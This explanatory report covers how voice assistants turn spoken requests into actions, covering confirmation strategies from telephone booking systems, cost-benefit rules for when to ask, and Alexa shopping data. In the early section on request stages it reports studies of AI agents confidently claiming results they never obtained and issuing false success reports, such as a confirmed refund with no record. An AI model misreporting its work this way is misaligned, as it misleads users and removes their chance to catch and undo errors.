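# Voice assistants and consequential tasks: what people delegate by voice, what they check on a screen, and how silent failure affects trust

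## How a spoken request becomes an action, and what a screen adds

A voice assistant, such as Apple's Siri, Amazon's Alexa or Google Assistant, is a program that people operate by talking to it. Voice assistants run on phones, in cars and on smart speakers, many of which have no display. For years people used them mostly to play music, set timers, check the weather and switch lights on and off. Newer assistants also work as agents, meaning AI systems that carry out actions in other software, such as sending a message, booking a table or paying a bill. Delegation means handing a task to an assistant in this way instead of carrying out the steps oneself.

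People delegate some tasks much more readily than others. *Ignorance is Bliss?* (Seymour and Such, 2023), a survey of 1,314 voice assistant owners in the UK, cites earlier studies in which people avoided features that seemed risky to them, such as shopping by voice. One popular explanation is that people want to see the details on a screen before anything important happens. The cases ahead, which range from telephone booking systems to the voice agents of 2026, will test this explanation. The evidence includes survey answers, behaviour at home, product design and legal requirements, which can support different conclusions. For example, a company may show a confirmation screen because a regulator requires it, whatever its customers would prefer.

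### One request in six stages

Suppose someone in a kitchen says "email Jon that I'll be late". Six things have to go right before the job is finished. (A 2023 study of trust after failures uses a finer division, into twelve sources of failure.)

The device first listens for a wake word, such as "Alexa", and then processes what follows. The typical error at this stage is a false activation, in which the assistant starts processing speech although nobody addressed it. Someone next to the speaker will probably notice, because it lights up or answers, but someone in the next room may not. Seymour and Such cite an analysis of Alexa logs in which 26% of requests came soon after another, usually a sign that the first attempt had failed. Of the remaining requests, 9.6% were misfires or impossible to process.

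Speech recognition comes next. Either a recogniser writes a transcript for a language model to work from, or a single model takes in the sound and produces the action directly. Laskar, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *From Text to Voice*, ran both designs on the same tasks and found them within 1.5 points of each other for all three models they compared, with no consistent winner. One practical advantage of a transcript is that a screen can show it. If "I'll be late" turns into "I'll be eight", a user looking at the transcript sees the mistake at once, while a user with no screen finds out only if the assistant reads the message aloud.

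The system then has to work out what the user wants done. It might save a draft when the user meant "send", and a reply of "I've written your email to Jon" would not reveal the mistake. It might also act when it should have asked a question. When Laskar and colleagues tested models on this choice, one model, Qwen3-Omni, recognised 93% of the cases that called for an action but only 44% of those that called for none.

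The assistant has to choose a tool and match "Jon" to an address. In examples from *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), one function looks up a contact by name, and another sends a message to an address, with a subject and a body. If the call omits the body or has a name in place of the address, it fails with an error that the assistant can respond to. Choosing the wrong person is worse because it produces no error. If the address book holds both a Jon and a John, the mail program will accept either address, and the user hears "emailing Jon" in both cases. Wrong details of this general kind are common. Among tasks that a model got right from text but wrong from speech, Laskar and colleagues found that the largest group of errors, between 40% and 57% depending on the model, had the right tool and fields but the wrong contents.

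The user cannot observe the execution stage. The mail service may, for example, return a response that looks successful but does not answer the request, which *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) defines as a silent API failure. (An API is the interface through which one program calls another.) What the agent does next depends heavily on how the tool failed. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), between 6% and 26% of the runs with a tool fault ended with the agent confidently stating a result it had never obtained. Agents tended to admit the failure when the tool refused outright, but partial data raised the fabrication rate to as much as 38%.

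In the last step, the assistant reports back to the user, for example by saying "Done, I've emailed Jon." The error at this step is a false success report, in which the assistant says it has finished a task when it has not. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, gives the example of an airline agent that confirms a $686 refund when the database has no record of one, which leaves the customer no reason to check further. Voice agents do this too. *VAmoS Bench* (2026), a set of simulated phone calls, found mismatches between what the agent said and what its tools had done in 10 of the 11 agents tested. A reply can also mislead without being false. Some of the failed calls in *τ-Voice* (2026) ended because the simulated caller took an ambiguous reply to mean that the agent had finished.

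A screen that shows the email before it is sent therefore lets the user catch a misheard word, a misread intention or the wrong Jon. It can't reveal failures in the last two stages, which come after the user approves the message. To detect those, the user needs separate evidence, such as the sent folder or a reply from Jon.

### Trust, stakes and silent failure

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. The agent can be a person or any automatic system. The paper distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour. The two often diverge, so a survey about trust cannot establish what people delegate. A cook with flour on both hands may rely on a speaker without trusting it much, while someone who trusts an assistant completely may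 still type an email because typing is less trouble.

Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is at the task. Overtrust exceeds what the system can do, and distrust falls short of it. Lee and See give examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits.

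A person may trust a voice assistant with some functions and not others. Lee and See call this functional specificity, and they think it makes good calibration more likely. So someone who lets Alexa set timers but not make payments may have judged it correctly. But people are more likely to overestimate what a system can do when its voice sounds natural and lifelike, according to research by Anuschka Schmitt described in LSE's *How far should we trust the voice of AI?* (2025).

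Stakes are how much the user would lose from a wrong action, including how hard it would be to undo. It helps to separate the size of the loss, its reversibility and the effect on other people, because everyday tasks rank differently on each.

| Task | Typical loss if it goes wrong | Can the user undo it? | Effect on other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timer | A spoiled meal | Yes, if the user notices in time | Little |
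| Shopping list | A wrong or missing item | Yes, until someone goes shopping | Mostly the household |
| Email | Seldom money; embarrassment or a leaked confidence | Hardly, once someone has read it | Direct: the recipient may act on it |
| Purchase | The price, or the trouble of a return | Often, by cancelling or returning | Usually little |
| Bank transfer | Up to the whole sum | With difficulty; it may depend on the bank or the recipient | Direct: someone else receives the money |

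An email ranks near the timer on money but is worse than most purchases in the other two columns, which may be part of the reason people hesitate over it. The entries describe only typical cases. The stakes are high when a timer reminds someone to take heart medicine, and low when an email tells Jon about a ten-minute delay.

A silent failure occurs when the assistant does not do a task, or does it wrongly, without telling the user. The false success report is one kind. A timer that never starts is another, if the device gives no sign of trouble. Silent failure changes the table above, because users can undo only the mistakes they know about. If the assistant announces that it could not reach Jon, the user phones him and loses half a minute. If it falsely reports success, Jon stands outside the restaurant wondering what happened. The user may also count the failed email as a success and trust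 the assistant a little more next time.

### Checking by ear and by eye

An assistant can let its user check the details of a request in several ways. With explicit confirmation, the assistant asks a question and waits for a yes before it acts. With implicit confirmation, it states what it understood while going ahead, so that the user can object. Designers of telephone systems considered early on when the extra question is worth the interruption. The assistant can speak the details aloud, which is called a read-back, or show them on a display for the user to read and approve, which is called on-screen verification.

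Brysbaert (2019) notes in *How many words do we read per minute?* that listeners have very little control over the pace and cannot return to a part they misunderstood, while readers set their own pace and can easily look back. Someone viewing an email on a screen can go straight to the "To" line, read the message, and then check the "To" line again. A listener who hears the recipient first has to remember it until the end of the message.

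Listening is also slower than reading. Brysbaert pooled 190 studies and estimated silent reading of English non-fiction at 238 words per minute and reading aloud at 183; audiobooks run at 140 to 180. A sixty-word email therefore takes about 15 seconds to read and 20 to 26 seconds to hear at audiobook pace. That is more a nuisance than a barrier, and people can follow faster speech. Kuperman, Kyröläinen and colleagues (2021), in *A Lingering Question Addressed*, found that people still understood speech well at 270 words per minute, almost exactly their reading speed for the same texts, but did much worse at 315.

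Following a text is easier than catching a mistake in it. In a laboratory study by Hong and Findlater, *Identifying speech input errors through audio-only interaction* (2018), people who listened to a recogniser's version of their own dictation missed more than half of the errors. In a follow-up study, people caught more errors when there were pauses between words. Replaying the audio did not help, and they caught fewer when it was sped up to 300 words per minute.

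In *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors*, Nowrin and Vertanen (2024) compared how often people missed different types of error. Their 48 participants recorded short sentences, heard the recognised version once, and marked what had changed. They located 62% of the missing words, 49% of the substituted words and 2% of the words the recogniser had added. Yet 94% agreed that finding errors at normal speed was easy, which is a kind of overtrust in their own hearing. When the system slowed the playback only where the recogniser was unsure, participants judged correctly 85% of the time whether a sentence contained an error, compared with 80% at normal speed, but this difference could be due to chance.

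Practice at listening to synthetic speech does not seem to help people catch recognition errors either. *Expanding a Large Inclusive Study of Human Listening Rates* (Bragg, Reinecke and Ladner, 2021) showed that visually impaired people can generally follow faster synthetic speech than sighted people. But in *Reviewing Speech Input with Audio* (Hong, Vaing and colleagues, 2020), 12 blind participants found only 40% of recognition errors, which was not significantly different from the result for 12 sighted participants.

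None of this proves that people catch more errors by reading than by listening, since readers overlook mistakes too. Verheijen, van Nes and colleagues (1995) compared the two directly in *Interference of speech recognition feedback during diagnostic tasks*, asking people to look for recognition errors while they worked on a medical diagnosis. The researchers found no difference between hearing and seeing the text, except that people detected substituted words better on a screen. The general advantage of a screen may therefore be smaller than most people would guess. But the exception matters for voice assistants, because a wrong recipient, amount or date is a substitution.

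Jon and John sound the same in a spoken read-back, so listening carefully doesn't help. A screen can show the difference in spelling or, better, the contact's surname and address. *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (2026) advises makers of dictation tools not to change words that sound alike. That is reasonable for the body of a message, where the context usually makes the meaning clear, but an address book offers much less context. With a voice-only assistant, one used with no screen available or in view, the remedy is to say the surname or spell out the address.

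Spelling out details takes time and doesn't catch every error. In *τ-Elicitation*, Ray and Barres (2026) had voice agents collect names, email addresses, dates and similar details from simulated callers. A text version of the agent passed all 200 tasks, while the four voice versions got between 14% and 41% right across all three sound conditions, which ranged from a normal line to heavy noise and interruptions. A fixed routine of spelling, reading back and correcting added 14 to 31 percentage points, and 21 to 28 seconds per call. When agents without this routine checked a value they had got wrong, they corrected it only 24% to 37% of the time. The simulated callers were programmed to spell accurately and correct every faulty read-back, so results would presumably be worse with human customers who miss errors.

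Speech is an excellent way to make a request. Ruan, Wobbrock and colleagues (2016) timed 48 students entering text on an iPhone in *Comparing Speech and Keyboard Text Entry for Short Messages in Two Languages*. The English speakers entered 153 words per minute by voice and 52 by keyboard. The students were copying set phrases in a quiet room, so these figures are an upper limit. Composing a message is harder, and Ruan and colleagues cite the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman's argument that speaking uses some of the same memory that people need for thinking. Across both languages, speech left slightly more errors in the finished text than the keyboard did (1.3% against 0.8%), and most participants preferred the keyboard for fixing them.

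People often speak a request when they are busy with something else, because speech leaves their hands and eyes free. That can make it hard to glance at the result, even though speaking and then checking a screen would seem to combine the advantages of both. A driver can dictate an email to Jon quickly but has no safe moment to look at the address.

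## Telephone dialogue systems: when a machine should ask before acting

Like the driver, people who rang an automated telephone line in the 1990s had no screen to look at. Companies still used these lines for travel and money. According to SRI's *Natural language speech recognition*, the stockbroker Charles Schwab became the first major corporation to deploy the research institute's software when it offered share prices by phone in 1996. Callers could name any of more than 13,000 stocks, funds and market indicators and hear the latest price, as American Banker's *Tech Bytes: Voice Response Quotes for Schwab Customers* reported. The service gave prices but did not trade, so if it misheard a company name, the caller usually lost only a few seconds. But Nuance, the company SRI set up to sell the technology, went on to build systems for travel reservations, product ordering and banking, where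 mistakes could do more harm.

### A call about a flight to Huntsville

The Communicator, built at Carnegie Mellon University, helped people plan air travel by phone. It asked for cities and dates, searched for flights and read out the results. Bohus's doctoral thesis, *Error Awareness and Recovery in Conversational Spoken Language Interfaces* (2007), reproduces a call that went badly.

The caller said twice that they wanted to leave from Urbana-Champaign, but the recogniser produced nothing usable either time, so the caller settled for Chicago. The system then asked for the destination. The caller said "Huntsville", which was not in the system's vocabulary, and the recogniser returned "Seoul". The system announced that the caller was travelling to Seoul and immediately asked what day. The caller protested and named Birmingham instead, but the recogniser's garbled version contained "P.M.",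 so the system moved the trip to the afternoon. It then offered a Korean Airlines flight. When the caller protested again, the system changed the day to Saturday.

Bohus distinguishes two kinds of error in this call. With Urbana-Champaign, the system extracted no meaning and said so, which is annoying but harmless. With Huntsville, it extracted a wrong meaning and carried on. Only the second kind can end in a silent failure. Together, the two kinds affected 32% of callers' utterances to the Communicator and occurred at least once in 66% of calls. In 26% of calls, the conversation broke down completely.

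### Explicit and implicit confirmation

The announcement about Seoul was an implicit confirmation. An explicit one would have been "Do you want to go to Seoul?" The explicit question lengthens every call, even when the system has everything right. An implicit confirmation adds almost no time when the system is right, but when it is wrong, the caller has to correct the city and deal with the question about the day at the same time.

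People find it hard to correct a system's mistakes. Krahmer, Swerts and colleagues (2001), in *Error Detection in Spoken Human-Machine Interaction*, studied 120 calls to two Dutch train timetable systems. Callers used an average of three words to answer a correct implicit confirmation and seven to answer an incorrect one, and they said nothing after one in ten incorrect confirmations. When the system asked an explicit question containing a wrong detail, only 57% of replies included "no" or an equivalent. Some callers just repeated the correct detail, which the recogniser could then get wrong again.

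Krahmer and colleagues recommend starting with implicit confirmation and switching to explicit questions as soon as there is trouble. Nuance's design guide *Requesting confirmation* recommends saving time in a different way, by asking once about a group of related items. It warns that unnecessary confirmation can double the length of an interaction.

Many systems chose between the two methods with a confidence score, a number from 0 to 1 that estimates how likely the recogniser's result is to be right. RoomLine, a Carnegie Mellon system for reserving conference rooms, accepted a result without comment if it scored above 0.8. Between 0.5 and 0.8 it confirmed implicitly, between 0.3 and 0.5 it asked explicitly, and below 0.3 it discarded the result. (One time in five it chose among the first three actions at random, to collect data.)

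Bohus also shows how to derive such thresholds by assigning values to the outcomes of each action. In one example, accepting a result is worth 2 points if the result is right and −4 if it is wrong. An explicit question is worth −4 if the result is right and 4 if it is wrong, and an implicit confirmation is worth 0 and 1 respectively. A system that weights these values by the confidence score and picks the best action asks explicitly below a score of about 0.43, confirms implicitly up to 0.71, and accepts anything higher. (The thesis gives 0.44 and 0.8, but the second figure does not follow from its own table.) If a wrong acceptance were worth −20 instead of −4, as it might be for a payment, a result would need a score above 0.91 to be accepted without confirmation. With the same recogniser and the same confidence scores, a system should therefore check more often when the stakes are higher.

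### What confirmation did to success, time and satisfaction

Danieli and Gerbino (1995), in *Metrics for evaluating dialogue strategies in a spoken language system*, compared two versions of an Italian train timetable service. One asked the caller explicit yes-or-no questions. In a sample call, the recogniser mistook Torino for Trento, and the caller had to answer four such questions before both cities were settled. The other version relied mostly on implicit confirmation. When it mistook Milano for Merano, it asked what time the caller wanted to leave Merano, and the caller corrected the error in a single reply.

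More calls succeeded with explicit questions. Among 20 people who had never used a computerised telephone service, 77.6% of calls succeeded with the explicit version and 51.0% with the other. Among 15 of the laboratory's staff, the figures were 96.6% and 83.3%. But calls with the explicit version took about 20 turns and just over five minutes, compared with 11 turns and about three minutes for the other version.

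The implicit version was hardly faster for newcomers once failed calls are counted. Someone who rang back after every failed call would have needed about 6.5 minutes per successful call with the implicit version and 6.8 with the explicit one, assuming that each attempt had the same chance of success. For the staff, the implicit version would still have been much quicker. The comparison is rough, because the explicit version also gave more information about each train, which lengthened its calls, and had other ways of coping with poor recognition. The recogniser was also very poor by later standards, with the system understanding only 51% of sentences in the first trial and 59% in the second.

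In *Empirically Evaluating an Adaptable Spoken Dialogue System*, Litman and Pan tested TOOT, a telephone system that gave American train times and could use explicit, implicit or no confirmation. Twenty new users made four calls each, and half of them could say "change strategy" at any time to change the type of confirmation or who led the conversation. Callers with this option succeeded in 80% of their calls, compared with 55% for the others, and were more satisfied. The five of them who started without confirmation all used the option at least once, but they changed who led the conversation more often than they changed the confirmation setting.

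Callers seemed to forgive a long call more readily than a failed one. In Litman and Pan's statistical model of satisfaction, accurate recognition had a weight of 0.45, success 0.33 and call time −0.14. But satisfaction depends on what callers believe happened. Marilyn Walker worked on ELVIS, which let people access their email by phone. Her *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection*, posted online in 2011, reports that perceived success had predicted satisfaction better than an objective measure of success. A caller who hangs up with the wrong train time without knowing it may therefore rate the system highly.

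In RoomLine, callers failed to correct 10% of the errors in explicit questions (29 of 279) and 51.5% of those in implicit confirmations (118 of 229). They returned to 49 of those 118 errors later in the call, and most of the rest did not matter to them. For example, someone who only needs a room on Friday morning can ignore a mistaken request for a whiteboard. Only 14 of the 118 errors affected the task and were never corrected.

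A system can also improve by making better use of the answers it gets, without asking more questions. RoomLine's original rules treated a "yes" as near-certain proof that a value was correct and a "no" as a reason to delete it. Bohus replaced them with a statistical model that weighed each reply alongside other evidence, such as how plausible the value was. In a trial with 40 non-native speakers of English, the success rate rose from 73.7% to 81.3%, a difference that was statistically significant only after Bohus adjusted for how poorly speech recognition had worked for each speaker. The benefit was greatest when recognition was poor but still usable. With 30% of words wrong, the estimated success rate rose from 64% to 78%.

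Nearly all of these callers were doing tasks set by researchers, and none risked missing a real train. *Dialogos*, a paper on another telephone system, reports that 71.7% of dialogues succeeded, or 84.5% excluding those with uncooperative callers. It recommends testing with real users.

### Horvitz on acting, asking or doing nothing

Bohus's table of costs and benefits follows an approach that Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research set out in 1999 in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. The paper describes LookOut, a program that read incoming email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It could open the calendar and fill in an appointment, ask the user first, or do nothing.

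The best choice is the one with the highest expected utility, meaning the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. For acting and for doing nothing, this gives:

- acting: *p* × (value of acting when the user wants it) + (1 − *p*) × (value of acting when the user does not)
- doing nothing: *p* × (value of inaction when the user wants help) + (1 − *p*) × (value of inaction when the user does not)

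Let *p* be the probability that the user wants the action, *G* what the user gains from a wanted action, compared with no action, and *L* what the user loses from an unwanted one. The expected gain, *pG*, equals the expected loss, (1 − *p*)*L*, when *p* is *L* / (*L* + *G*), and acting is the better choice above that threshold. If an unwanted action does nine times as much harm as a wanted one does good, the program should be more than 90% sure before it acts.

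Asking is usually less useful than acting at once if the user wants the action, and less harmful if the user doesn't. The program should therefore ask when *p*, the probability that the user wants the action, is in a middle range, do nothing when it is lower, and act when it is higher. If the question is annoying enough, this middle range disappears. The thresholds also depend on the situation. For example, an interruption is more disruptive when the user is concentrating on something else, so the program should be surer before it acts.

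Some wrong guesses by LookOut were acceptable because it left the user to edit and save the appointment. If it couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it showed the relevant week instead. Horvitz recommends this kind of fallback, in which the system does less but does it correctly. It gives an assistant an alternative to asking or acting, such as saving an email as a draft. In a 2026 university design course, Mutlu still presented Horvitz's paper as the foundational framework for systems that act on their own initiative.

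Paek and Horvitz (2000), in *Conversation as Action Under Uncertainty*, applied the same reasoning to speech. They separate four things a system may be unsure of: whether the person is talking to it, what the words were, what the person meant, and whether the two are engaged in the same activity. What the system should ask depends on which of these is in doubt. One of their prototypes, an automated receptionist, received a badly garbled version of a visitor's request to contact Fred Smith. It still assigned a high enough probability to the visitor's purpose that it offered to call Smith without asking anything first. With another visitor, the most likely problem was the words, so the receptionist said that it might not have heard properly and asked the visitor to repeat the request.

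In a third example, the user keeps rejecting what the system proposes. Asking for confirmation has the highest expected utility at first, but after the third turn it becomes better to stop and look for the cause of the trouble, or to give up. These examples are demonstrations rather than a trial with users.

### A simple rule for voice assistants

A voice assistant usually faces an easier choice than LookOut did, because the user has just asked for something. The assistant mainly has to decide whether to check the details before acting. Four quantities matter:

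- *e*, the chance that the details are wrong
- *d*, the share of such errors that the check catches
- *C*, the cost of an error that nobody catches
- *q*, the cost of asking

Without a check, the expected loss is *e* × *C*. With one, the user always pays *q*, and the errors that slip through cost *e* × (1 − *d*) × *C* on average. Subtracting the second total from the first gives the value of asking:

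**value of asking = *e* × *d* × *C* − *q***

The assistant should ask when the result is positive. If it can ask in several ways, it should use the one with the highest value. For simplicity, this rule assumes that fixing a caught error takes no further time or effort.

The following numbers are illustrative, and both checks and errors are measured in the user's time. Suppose one request in 20 contains an error (*e* = 0.05). A read-back takes 5 seconds and catches 70% of errors. This is less than the 90% that RoomLine's callers corrected after explicit questions, but more than the roughly half of substituted words that listeners located in the dictation study described earlier. A screen check takes 20 seconds, including the time to pick up the phone, and catches 95%. A wrong song wastes 10 seconds, a wrong email 10 minutes and a wrong bank transfer two hours.

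| Task | Cost of an uncaught error (*C*) | Value of a read-back | Value of a screen check | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play a song | 10 | −4.7 | −19.5 | Play it without asking |
| Send an email | 600 | 16 | 8.5 | Read-back |
| Transfer money | 7,200 | 247 | 322 | Screen check |

The two checks take the same total time on average when an uncaught error wastes 1,200 seconds (20 minutes). Above that, the screen check saves time overall because it catches more errors, even though it takes 15 seconds longer.

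These results depend heavily on the error rate. If only one request in 100 contains an error, the tie moves up to 6,000 seconds. The screen is then only slightly better for the transfer, by 48 to 45, and asking about the email is no longer worthwhile. The user's situation matters too. At the original error rate, a read-back is better even for the transfer if the cook with floury hands would need more than 95 seconds to wash them, find the phone and check the details. By this reckoning, people should want a screen for some tasks and in some circumstances, and a preference for screens in every case would need another explanation.

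The rule doesn't account for failures after the user approves, and it assumes that the system recognises the user's answer correctly. When RoomLine explicitly asked callers to confirm something incorrect, 72% of their replies contained some form of "no", but the recogniser's output contained one in only 61%. Most of the lost answers were recognised as other words, not as "yes". Even if an assistant mistook one "no" in ten for a "yes", the value of reading back the email would fall only from 16 to 13.9. But errors tend to cluster, since noise that garbled the request may also garble the answer. Studies that Bohus cites found that people's corrections were two to three times as likely to be misrecognised as their other utterances, partly because frustrated people speak differently. Bohus's software could let callers press 1 for yes and 0 for no, which avoids the problem on a telephone but not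 on a speaker across the room. An assistant might also take a "yes" from an unrelated conversation, as an Amazon Echo once did.

Repeated questions may also stop working. If 19 read-backs out of 20 are correct, users learn to say "yes" without listening, and *d* falls. For the email, a read-back is worthwhile only if users catch at least 17% of errors. A needless question about a song takes five seconds and may also make the user less attentive when the assistant asks about money. The telephone experiments did not measure this effect, although Krahmer and colleagues found callers who accepted wrong details, some by accident and some on purpose.

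Finally, people may weigh losses more heavily than the rule does. An email to the wrong person might take ten minutes to sort out and embarrass the sender for a week. If someone minds that mistake twice as much as the lost time alone, it counts as 1,200 seconds instead of 600, and the two checks tie. Anyone who minds it more than that has good reason to check the email on a screen before it is sent.

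## The Amazon Echo from 2014 to 2024: few purchases and one message sent by mistake

If people weigh errors roughly as this rule does, they should give cheap requests to a speaker without a screen and keep expensive ones for a phone or computer. Amazon's Echo gave millions of households the chance to do that. The Echo, which went on sale in 2014, was a speaker with microphones and, on most models, no display. Its assistant, Alexa, could order goods and send messages as well as play music. (Amazon has since replaced this version of the assistant with Alexa+.)

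### What people asked for

Amazon and Google let customers see a log of the requests their speakers have handled. For *Music, Search, and IoT* (2019), Tawfiq Ammari of the University of Michigan and researchers at Mozilla and Yahoo collected logs from 170 owners. The 82 Alexa logs contained 193,665 commands and covered an average of 210 days each. The 88 Google Home logs contained 65,499 and covered an average of 110 days. On days when they used their speakers, Alexa owners gave an average of 18 commands and Google Home owners 23.

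Music, search and controlling household devices were the three largest categories on both speakers. About 17% of Alexa commands and 10% of Google Home commands controlled household devices, mostly lights, according to Mozilla's summary of the study. Jokes, weather reports, timers and alarms were also common. Mozilla does not list shopping among the uses. In a 2017 ranking of ten uses of smart speakers, reported in MediaPost's *Top Use Of Amazon Alexa, Google Home*, email and texts came ninth and ordering products last.

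The low rank of email does not fit what people said they wanted. PwC's *Staying silent*, an article on the consultancy's surveys, reports that most consumers preferred speaking to typing for sending a text or email and for searching. But PwC asked about voice assistants in general, and someone dictating a text to a phone, unlike an Echo owner, can usually see the words before sending them.

Besides being low-stakes, the popular requests let the user know at once whether they worked, because the music plays or the lamp comes on. A wrong timer is less obvious, but Amazon (2018) told two US senators in a letter that if Alexa set one for 13 minutes instead of 30 in a noisy kitchen, the customer would normally notice from Alexa's reply. Users get much less evidence of whether a message or an order went through correctly. People may therefore have favoured music and lights partly because those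 tasks can hardly fail silently, though the logs are not enough to separate this explanation from the one about stakes.

Errors were frequent. About 11% of the Alexa entries and 17% of the Google Home entries were requests the device had not understood or conversation it had mistaken for a command, although Mozilla warns that the two companies log errors differently. In the Alexa logs that Seymour and Such cite, about a third of all requests showed some sign of trouble, which people will tolerate when they are using the device to play music.

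Owners could also use the same logs to check on a screen what their speaker had heard. About 70% of the people Ammari's team surveyed knew that the logs existed, but only about 11% had ever viewed or deleted an entry. This is weak evidence against the idea that users insist on checking, because people have little reason to look up an old request for music.

### Buying by voice

When Amazon launched the Echo, many people thought the company mainly wanted another way to sell things, according to Statista's *Alexa, I Don't Trust You To Be My Shopping Assistant*. The consultancy OC&C expected voice shopping through all companies' devices to grow from $2 billion in 2018 to $40 billion by 2022, Anand (2018) reported in *The Reality Behind Voice Shopping Hype* for the technology news site The Information. Amazon encouraged voice shopping by discounting items ordered through Alexa, including during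 its Prime Day sale.

To buy something, the customer asked Alexa to order it and then had to answer "yes" when Alexa asked for confirmation. Telephone systems had used the same kind of explicit confirmation. The fact-checking site Snopes tested the process on two devices for *Alexa Orders Dollhouse and Cookies*, and each time Alexa presented one item with its price and waited for a spoken answer. Customers could return physical goods ordered by mistake free of charge.

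Gizmodo noted in 2017 that Amazon turned voice ordering on by default and that Alexa could not yet tell one person's voice from another's. Owners could switch ordering off or require a confirmation code before every order. A code helps stop the wrong person from ordering, but it doesn't show whether Alexa has picked the right product. Anyone who hears the owner say the code can also learn it.

Two people briefed on Amazon's internal figures told Anand only about 2% of people with Alexa devices had bought anything by voice in the first seven months of 2018. One of them said about 90% of those buyers had not tried again. A larger share, 20%, had used related commands, such as asking about deals or where a parcel was.

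An Amazon spokeswoman replied that "millions of customers use Alexa to shop". Quartz's *Almost no Alexa owners have bought anything with their voice* reports that another spokesperson disputed the figures but offered no others. Amazon's claim and the figures may both be right. Amazon had sold about 50 million Alexa devices, so 2% would be about a million buyers if every device had a different owner. But 20% would be 10 million people, and Amazon could fairly say that someone who asks for the day's deals is shopping.

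Surveys from the same year gave much higher numbers:

| Source | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anand, from Amazon's internal figures | Alexa owners who had bought by voice so far in 2018 | about 2% |
| Anand, from Amazon's internal figures | Alexa owners who had used other shopping commands | 20% |
| Survey of about 1,200 US adults, cited by Anand | Speaker owners who had ever bought by voice | 26.1% |
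| The same survey | Speaker owners who said they shopped by voice monthly | about 16% |
| comScore survey, cited by Statista | Speaker owners who had ever placed an order | 3 in 10 |
| PwC | US users of voice assistants who had ever bought by voice | 50% |

Some of the gap arises because the figures cover different periods. The 2% covers only 2018, which Quartz's headline leaves out, so someone who last bought batteries by voice in 2016 belongs in the 26% but not in the 2%. The difference in period can't explain the 16% who said they shopped by voice every month. If they had all been buying through Alexa, far more than 2% would have appeared in seven months of records. Some of them presumably owned a Google Home, and others may have counted adding milk to a shopping list as shopping. Memory is also unreliable. *He Is Just Like Me* (2020), a study of 18 families with Google Home speakers,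 used logs as well as interviews because people can be inaccurate about their own behaviour over time.

The 2% figure also has weaknesses. It comes from unnamed people, and the 90% comes from only one of them. Anyone who made a first purchase in July had little time to make a second. Still, the 2% is the only figure in the table that counts purchases instead of recollections, and a later source is consistent with it. Dashbot's *Exploring usage behavior of Alexa and Google Home voice assistants* (2019), the analytics company's third yearly survey, found that buying through the devices had declined.

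### Why so few people bought

Distrust is the reason people gave most readily for not shopping by voice. Nearly half of the Americans who told PwC they would not shop by voice said they did not trust the assistant to get the order right, or did not trust it with payments. In comScore's survey, security worries were the biggest obstacle.

Distrust explains why some people never started buying by voice better than it explains why others bought once and stopped. In PwC's survey, 80% of American voice shoppers were satisfied. The people in Amazon's records may have differed, but if they felt the same, most of them were happy with their purchase and still did not make another. Distrust is also not among the four main reasons for giving up smart speakers that Long and Chilton (2023) identified from interviews. Those were slow input and output, trouble with complex tasks, difficulty finding out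 what the speaker can do, and a mistaken idea of how it works.

Slow spoken output makes it hard to compare products when shopping. A website shows a dozen cameras with prices, photographs and reviews, and the shopper can go back and forth between them. A speaker has to describe them one after another, and by the third camera few people will remember the price of the first.

The purchases people did make support this explanation. Anand reported that they tended to order paper towels, detergent and other household staples. About 30% of the users in PwC's survey had bought meals or groceries by voice, and only 3% had bought clothing. Someone reordering detergent has already chosen the product and knows roughly what it costs, unlike someone ordering a new coat. Distrust of Alexa with money doesn't explain the difference, because it should deter people from both orders, which use the same microphone,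 account and bank card. Walmart made use of shoppers' earlier choices in 2019, when it let customers reorder groceries through Siri. Future Mind's *OK Google, Where Should We Implement the Voice Assistant?* describes how a request for orange juice added the carton that the customer had bought last time.

Lower stakes could account for some of the difference between groceries and clothing. People buy food more often than clothes, and the wrong detergent is less of a nuisance than a coat that doesn't fit.

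Price is harder to judge. A shopper who hears only one price can't easily compare it with others to tell whether it is good. Amazon's discounts should have reduced that worry, but sales remained low. The discounts might explain why some customers bought once and never came back, if they wanted the bargain and had no interest in buying by voice. Anand's sources gave no figures that would settle this.

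Habit probably limited voice shopping for every kind of product. People already had a way to shop that worked, and an analysis of the same 65,499 Google Home commands found that owners seldom explored new topics. Future Mind, a software agency, ran a study for a Polish logistics company in 2026 and reports that habit largely decided whether participants preferred typing or talking to an AI assistant, though it gives no sample size. Participants also preferred to type tracking numbers and addresses, partly because they expected to have to check anything they dictated. But habit alone does not explain why ten times as many people had bought food by voice as had bought clothing.

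On this evidence, the low sales through Alexa are best explained by the difficulty of comparing products by ear, though distrust kept some people from ever trying. The low sales are therefore good evidence that people need a screen to choose between products, such as six cameras they want to see side by side. They provide little evidence about whether users also require on-screen verification, such as reading the price and address before paying for a product they have already chosen.

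### The dollhouse orders

The most famous purchase through Alexa was a dollhouse, and the story grew as it spread. In early January 2017, news outlets reported that a six-year-old in Texas had ordered one through her family's Echo. A $160 dollhouse and four pounds of sugar cookies arrived, according to The Register's *TV anchor says live on-air 'Alexa, order me a dollhouse'* (2017). The family's Alexa log recorded the girl asking, "Can you play dollhouse with me and get me a dollhouse?"

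Snopes noticed that Alexa's reply in that log was an apology for not finding an answer, so this exchange alone cannot have placed the order. When Snopes staff repeated the girl's question, they got a playlist. Amazon told Adweek that the story was probably untrue because the girl would have had to make four mistakes: asking for each of the two items and confirming each one. But a child who wants a dollhouse and cookies may well say "yes" twice deliberately. According to an account in the AI Incident Database, the parents later set up a purchase code and gave the dollhouse to a children's hospital.

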